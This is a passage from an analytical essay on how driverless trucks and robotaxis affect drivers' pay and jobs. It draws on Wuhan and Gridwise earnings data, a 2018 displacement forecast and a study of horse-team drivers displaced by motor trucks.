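Driverless trucks are much rarer. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, had five in October 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). It expects to have a couple of hundred by the end of 2026. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* lists routes linking Dallas with Houston and Laredo, and Fort Worth with El Paso and Phoenix. Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that a customer of Aurora's competitor Kodiak was running ten driverless trucks in the autumn of 2025. Volvo and its partners began a service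 in Texas in October 2026.

Goldman Sachs predicts that the world's robotaxi fleet will grow from about 7,000 cars to about 6 million in 2035, so the fleet would have to nearly double every year for a decade. The consultancy McKinsey, cited by TribLive, expects 13% of heavy trucks on American roads to drive themselves by 2035.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

So few driverless trucks are in use that any effect on truck drivers' pay would be too small to measure, but taxi drivers in some cities already compete with robotaxis.

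The largest measured effect comes from Wuhan, a Chinese city with an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, where the arrival of the robotaxi service Apollo Go cut their average daily income by 10.9%. Yu et al. estimated this from more than 200,000 daily income records using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in income among drivers exposed to a new competitor with the change among drivers not exposed, or not yet exposed. In a survey, the drivers also reported longer hours and more stress, and said that robotaxis made them more inclined to look for other work.

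That is a large loss for a small competitor. China Policy reports that Apollo Go was handling 3,900 orders a day in Wuhan and was forecast to reach 16,800, or 4.3% of orders, by the end of 2024. On that basis, 3,900 would be about 1%. Fixed costs could explain some of the gap between the drivers' loss and Apollo Go's share of orders. If a driver takes 500 yuan a day in fares and spends 250 on renting and running the cab, losing 5% of the fares cuts what he keeps by 10%. The robotaxis may also have worked mainly in the busiest districts. But part of the loss could have come from something else that affected the same drivers at the same time, such as more ride-hailing cars.

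American evidence comes mostly from Gridwise, which tracks the earnings of Uber and Lyft drivers. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier in five areas with robotaxis, and 2.6% fewer nationwide, according to Gridwise figures reported by Quartz. If those areas would otherwise have followed the national trend, robotaxis account for about half of the decline there. Gridwise Analytics (2026) also found that hourly pay fell in three of the five areas while it rose nationwide.

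Gridwise's later figures are less gloomy. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the incentive pay that Uber and Lyft add to each trip in robotaxi cities fell from $0.41 to $0.18, but bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43, for a net increase of $0.70 a trip. In San Francisco, which has more robotaxis than any other American city, the platforms took 47% less in fees and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The platforms may be paying more to keep drivers. Or casual drivers may have quit and those who remain may be working longer hours, which would raise quarterly earnings even if hourly pay fell.

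Some drivers report much heavier losses. In interviews for The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, experienced drivers in Austin said their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year, when only about 100 Waymo cars worked there. At Waymo's fleet-wide average of about 20 trips per car per day, those cars would have made about 2,000 trips a day, probably too few to take a third of the work from drivers across the city.

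All of these figures describe people who still drive. Nobody has published how many drivers stopped or what they earned next, and the same data are missing for workers who left the iron ore mines.

### The new roles

Robotaxis will not do away with the need for technicians and operators, according to the head of Waymo in Fortune's *Despite fears of drivers losing their jobs to robotaxis*. Stumpf adds teleoperators, who help cars from a distance. The cars also need cleaning, charging and repair. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, says people forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". Paid staff take over some of these tasks when the driver goes.

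The number of new jobs this creates depends mainly on how many cars one person can look after. Suppose a taxi driver completes two trips an hour and works 40 hours a week. Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips in June would have kept about 6,250 such drivers busy, or 1.8 for each car. At that rate, 4,000 cars do the work of about 7,100 drivers. Keeping one support worker on duty day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, because a week has 168 hours. The table applies these assumptions to different staffing levels, counting remote assistants, cleaners and technicians together.

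| Cars per support worker on duty | New roles for 4,000 cars | New roles per driving job |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,800 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1,680 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 840 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 420 | 0.06 |

BHP promised about three new roles for every eight driving jobs at its South Flank mine. To match that ratio, Waymo would need about one support worker on duty for every six cars. A company trying to make money from cheap rides has good reason to employ fewer. The table doesn't include the engineers who write the software, but a company doesn't need to double their number when it doubles its fleet.

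Cleaning driverless cars takes little training, so those jobs are the easiest for former drivers to get, but they are unlikely to pay better than driving did. Repairing the cars' sensors takes a background in electronics. A remote assistant, like a mine controller, needs to understand traffic, which an experienced taxi driver should be good at.

### The industry's case and the drivers' case

Trucking companies argue that driverless trucks fill jobs that people don't want. Trucking Dive reports Aurora's claim that the 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso is hard to staff and hard for a driver to finish in a day. A supporter quoted by TribLive thinks driverless trucks could also bring as much growth as the Interstate Highway System.

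Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that Uber, whose business depends on human drivers, argues for a managed mixture of drivers and robotaxis. In China, the economist He Bin says that holding back driverless taxis would hurt technology companies and programmers, and that ride-hailing drivers can find other jobs. He adds that these drivers themselves took work from taxi drivers.

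He Bin is partly right about that. An Oxford study described in Fortune (2017) found that when Uber entered a city, the number of both employed and self-employed drivers rose, while employed taxi drivers' earnings fell by as much as 10%. But Uber brought in more drivers, so a taxi driver who lost fares could switch to the new service, an option that a robotaxi company doesn't offer.

The drivers' union in Atlanta wants limits on the number of robotaxis and more data reporting. It says members' incomes are falling while Waymo expands, but it has no combined figures to prove this, only anecdotes and members' screenshots of their earnings. It accepts that higher fuel, insurance and repair costs may have played a part. Some of its demands would need state action, and Georgia law broadly permits driverless vehicles.

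Wang Guoqiang, a 63-year-old driver in Wuhan, made an argument to Reuters that an English thresher of 1830 might have recognised. He said ride-hailing was "work for the lowest class" and that if it disappeared, those workers would have nothing left to do.

### A forecast from 2018

The most detailed early forecast for American drivers is *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Groshen, Helper and colleagues, 2018). It predicts that driverless cars and trucks will eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over about 30 years, and that displaced workers will lose an average of $80,000 each in lifetime income.

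Groshen and colleagues set out several scenarios for how quickly driverless cars and trucks would spread, then estimated what share of the jobs in each driving occupation would disappear. They subtracted the workers who would have left those jobs anyway. For the rest, they used records of past layoffs to estimate how many would be unemployed or leave the workforce, and how much they would earn.

The earnings estimate draws on Davis and von Wachter's study, which found an average loss of 1.7 years' pay, or about $80,000 for a worker earning about $47,000 a year. If drivers fare more like the American coal workers, who lost about $147,000 each over eight years, $80,000 is too low. Groshen and colleagues also left out the further jobs that disappear when laid-off workers spend less. But they note that their totals would be too high if vehicles spread more slowly than they assumed, or if employers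 kept and retrained many drivers.

The gains they cite, which others had estimated at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, would cover the drivers' total loss of about $180 billion at least four times over in a single year. As with the tomato harvester, the gains could be large enough to compensate the workers without anyone paying them. One of the two sources for the estimated gains is Securing America's Future Energy, the advocacy group that commissioned the forecast.

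Groshen and colleagues studied seven earlier disruptions for guidance, including Australian mining, the Industrial Revolution, aircraft autopilots and cash machines. They conclude that new technology brings large benefits in the long run, but that the benefits can arrive late and displaced workers are often not compensated for their losses. They decided not to forecast the number of new jobs, because indirect job gains are much harder to predict than job losses.

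Their forecast has large numbers of drivers being displaced only after 2030, with a peak of about 100,000 a year in the 2040s. Trucks are so far on that schedule, but taxis may be ahead of it. If Waymo adds 16,000 cars in the 14 months to the end of 2027, and each does the work of 1.8 full-time drivers, the new cars would do the work of about 29,000 drivers. That is an annual rate of about a quarter of the forecast's peak, from one company and well before 2030.

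The comparison overstates the jobs lost, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves, and some drivers will leave the job for other reasons. Waymo may also miss its target, as Rio Tinto missed its early target for haul trucks.

### Horse-team drivers and the motor truck

Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, lost their work to the motor truck in the 1920s. In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to them, with today's truck drivers in mind.

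They were mainly interested in the years before the trucks took over. A young worker who chooses a trade has to consider what it will pay later as well as now. Suppose another job pays $50,000 a year throughout a career. Driving pays *w*, but there is a 30% chance that machines will cut that to $30,000 in the second half of the career. Ignoring interest, driving is as good as the other job only if

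*w* + 0.7*w* + 0.3 × 30,000 = 100,000

so *w* has to be about $53,500, or 7% more. Cavounidis and colleagues call such a premium an obsolescence rent. Their model predicts that when a trade seems likely to disappear, young people avoid it, the workforce shrinks and ages, and pay rises. When the machine arrives, pay collapses.

They counted teamsters in the full American censuses and compared the result with registrations of motor trucks.

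| Year | Male teamsters | Share of employed men | Registered trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% | – |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% | about 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% | just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% | about 3.5 million (1929) |

Teamsters as a group grew older before their trade collapsed. Using linked census data, Cavounidis and colleagues found that men who were 20 in 1910 were about 66% as likely to become teamsters over the next ten years as men of that age had been in the previous decade. Those who were already teamsters at 20 were about 80% as likely to stay as their counterparts a decade earlier. The oldest men became more likely to join, perhaps because they expected to retire before trucks took over.

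The evidence on pay, from union wage scales in five cities between 1913 and 1931, supports the model less strongly. Teamsters' pay relative to other trades rose from 1917, peaked in 1919, then fell below its pre-war level and stayed there. But the peak is only marginally significant, and it came at the end of a war that disrupted pay in many trades. Cavounidis and colleagues argue that wartime demand for haulage can't explain it, because the railways carried about the same amount of freight throughout. But men leaving for the army could also have raised teamsters' pay, even if fear of trucks had no effect.

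Teamsters who changed occupations between 1920 and 1930 went mostly into the ones in this table, which shows the percentage of each age group entering them.

| Age | Labourer | Farmer | Truck or tractor driver | Manager, proprietor or official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–35 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| 36–45 | 18 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 46–55 | 23 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| 56–65 | 25 | 19 | 5 | 8 |

Across all four groups, about one in ten became a truck or tractor driver, and nearly twice as many became labourers. Younger men were more than twice as likely as the oldest to get the new driving jobs. Many of the older men went into farming in a decade when tractors were beginning to reduce the need for farm workers. These figures leave out men who had no job in 1930, and they don't include wages, so they can't show how changing jobs affected the men's pay.

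Teamsters had one advantage over modern truck drivers, because the machine that replaced their horses still needed a driver. Even so, only a minority of the men who left teamster work went on to drive motor vehicles. In 1909 a writer in *Scientific American* warned that two weeks at the factory would not turn a stable hand into a competent driver.

Cavounidis and colleagues think American truck driving may already be at the stage where fewer people enter the trade and the workforce ages. Between 2004–2006 and 2020–2022 the average age of new drivers rose by about a year and a half, and younger drivers became less likely to stay. The evidence on pay and the number of drivers is mixed and varies with the data they use. The ageing could have other causes, such as long weeks away from home.

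### Growth in output

Rio Tinto's growth could offset its lost driving jobs because haul truck drivers were only about one in eight of its Pilbara workers, whereas a taxi driver does nearly all the work of carrying a passenger. If robotaxis need 0.12 new roles for every driving job they replace, rides would have to grow to more than eight times their current number to keep employment from falling. Even at 0.39 new roles, rides would have to grow to about two and a half times their current number.

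Cheaper taxis might bring growth on the smaller of those scales, since Uber's arrival increased the numbers of both rides and drivers. Freight has less room to grow. Transport is a small part of the price of most goods, so people would not buy many more of them if its cost halved. Truck driving therefore resembles grain and cotton farming, where limited demand kept the scale effect small. Taxis are more like the iron ore mines, but a far larger share of their workforce is at risk.

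### Labour shortage

The Pilbara mines were short of staff, and American trucking companies say they are too. The American Trucking Associations reported a "historic" shortage of drivers in 2021. If the shortage is real, driverless trucks will mostly take jobs that few people want, as cotton machines partly did after workers left in the 1940s.

Judging by the horse-team study, drivers may be scarce because young people expect the job to disappear. If so, the prospect of driverless trucks is causing the shortage, and the shortage offers drivers little protection once the trucks arrive. A shortage on the El Paso route also doesn't mean that drivers are scarce on shorter, better-paid routes.

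Taxi services are rarely short of drivers. China had 6.57 million registered ride-hailing drivers at the end of 2023, 1.48 million of whom had registered that year. This supply of drivers is closer to the supply of farm workers in southern England in 1830. Low wages could slow the adoption of robotaxis, as they slowed the adoption of the threshing machine.

### Who employs the drivers

BHP could move drivers between pits because it owned the pits and the trucks and employed the drivers, whereas Waymo has no drivers to move. Maryland Smith (2026) contrasts Uber and Lyft, which connect independent drivers with passengers and take a share of each fare, with Waymo, which runs its own integrated service. The company that buys the machines is therefore not one that drivers work through, and it has no obligations to them.

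Atlanta's drivers can't bargain with Waymo as the coal miners' union did with the mine owners, so they have to ask the state for limits. Georgia's cotton pickers also had no claim on the Californian growers who undercut them, so robotaxis resemble mechanised farms more than mines in this respect.

Trucking lies between mining and farming. Aurora's customers include established haulage firms such as Hirschbach Motor Lines, which could move long-distance drivers to local routes. A firm with a few trucks that loses a contract to a driverless competitor has no other routes to give its drivers.

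### Self-employed drivers

Like Telangana's rice transplanters, Uber and Lyft drivers lose work gradually, a few trips at a time. No employer dismisses them, so they receive no redundancy pay and are not counted in layoffs. Many can leave easily because, like California's casual farm workers, they do the job part-time alongside other work. The losses fall hardest on those who depend on driving for a living, particularly if they borrowed to buy a car.

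A self-employed truck driver might one day buy or lease a driverless truck and work as a contractor, as some owners of threshing machines and tractors did. But drivers with little capital will be unable to do this, as most farm labourers were.

### Where the new roles are

Taxi drivers are better placed than most miners were because they live in large cities with many other employers, unlike the miners of McDowell County. Driverless cars have to be cleaned and repaired near where they operate, so some of the new jobs will be within the drivers' reach. But remote assistants, like the controllers in Perth who manage trucks in the Pilbara, can work anywhere with a good connection, and a company could put them wherever wages are low.

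Truck drivers' homes are more scattered. If the new jobs gather around depots in cities such as Dallas and Phoenix, drivers from small towns will face the same choice as Pilbara residents between moving to the new work and looking for something else nearby. Groshen and colleagues expect a stronger effect on unemployment in communities with many drivers than in the country as a whole.

### Speed of adoption

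Robotaxis, like driverless haul trucks, spread place by place, so the growth rate that matters to a driver is the one in his own city. Robotaxis have spread much further in San Francisco than in Denver, where Waymo has only dozens of cars.

Financial losses may slow the spread of driverless trucks and taxis. The broker Haitong International estimated in 2024 that Apollo Go was losing almost $11,000 a year on each car in Wuhan, and Aurora's quarterly loss is far larger than its revenue. Driverless trucks seem likely to spread unevenly outwards from Texas, as cotton-picking machines did from the West. Robotaxis could spread much faster within a city, as driverless haul trucks do within a single mine.

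The timing of job losses will matter as well as their speed, because drivers displaced in a slump would struggle to find other work, as farm workers did in the early 1930s.

### Drivers' ages

Groshen and colleagues calculated that the average displaced driver would have about 16 years of work left, which implies a typical age of about 50. That is a bad age to lose a trade, as it was for the older teamsters. Drivers are more like the ageing workforce left in Brazil's cane fields than the young Norwegian women who eventually gained from milking machines.

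Because of their age, many drivers will also retire before driverless vehicles replace them. If drivers' remaining careers are spread evenly between 0 and 32 years, about 3% of today's drivers retire each year. If the change took 20 years, more than 60% of them could retire as drivers, provided companies hired few new ones. If it took four years, as the switch to tomato harvesters did, only about one in eight could.
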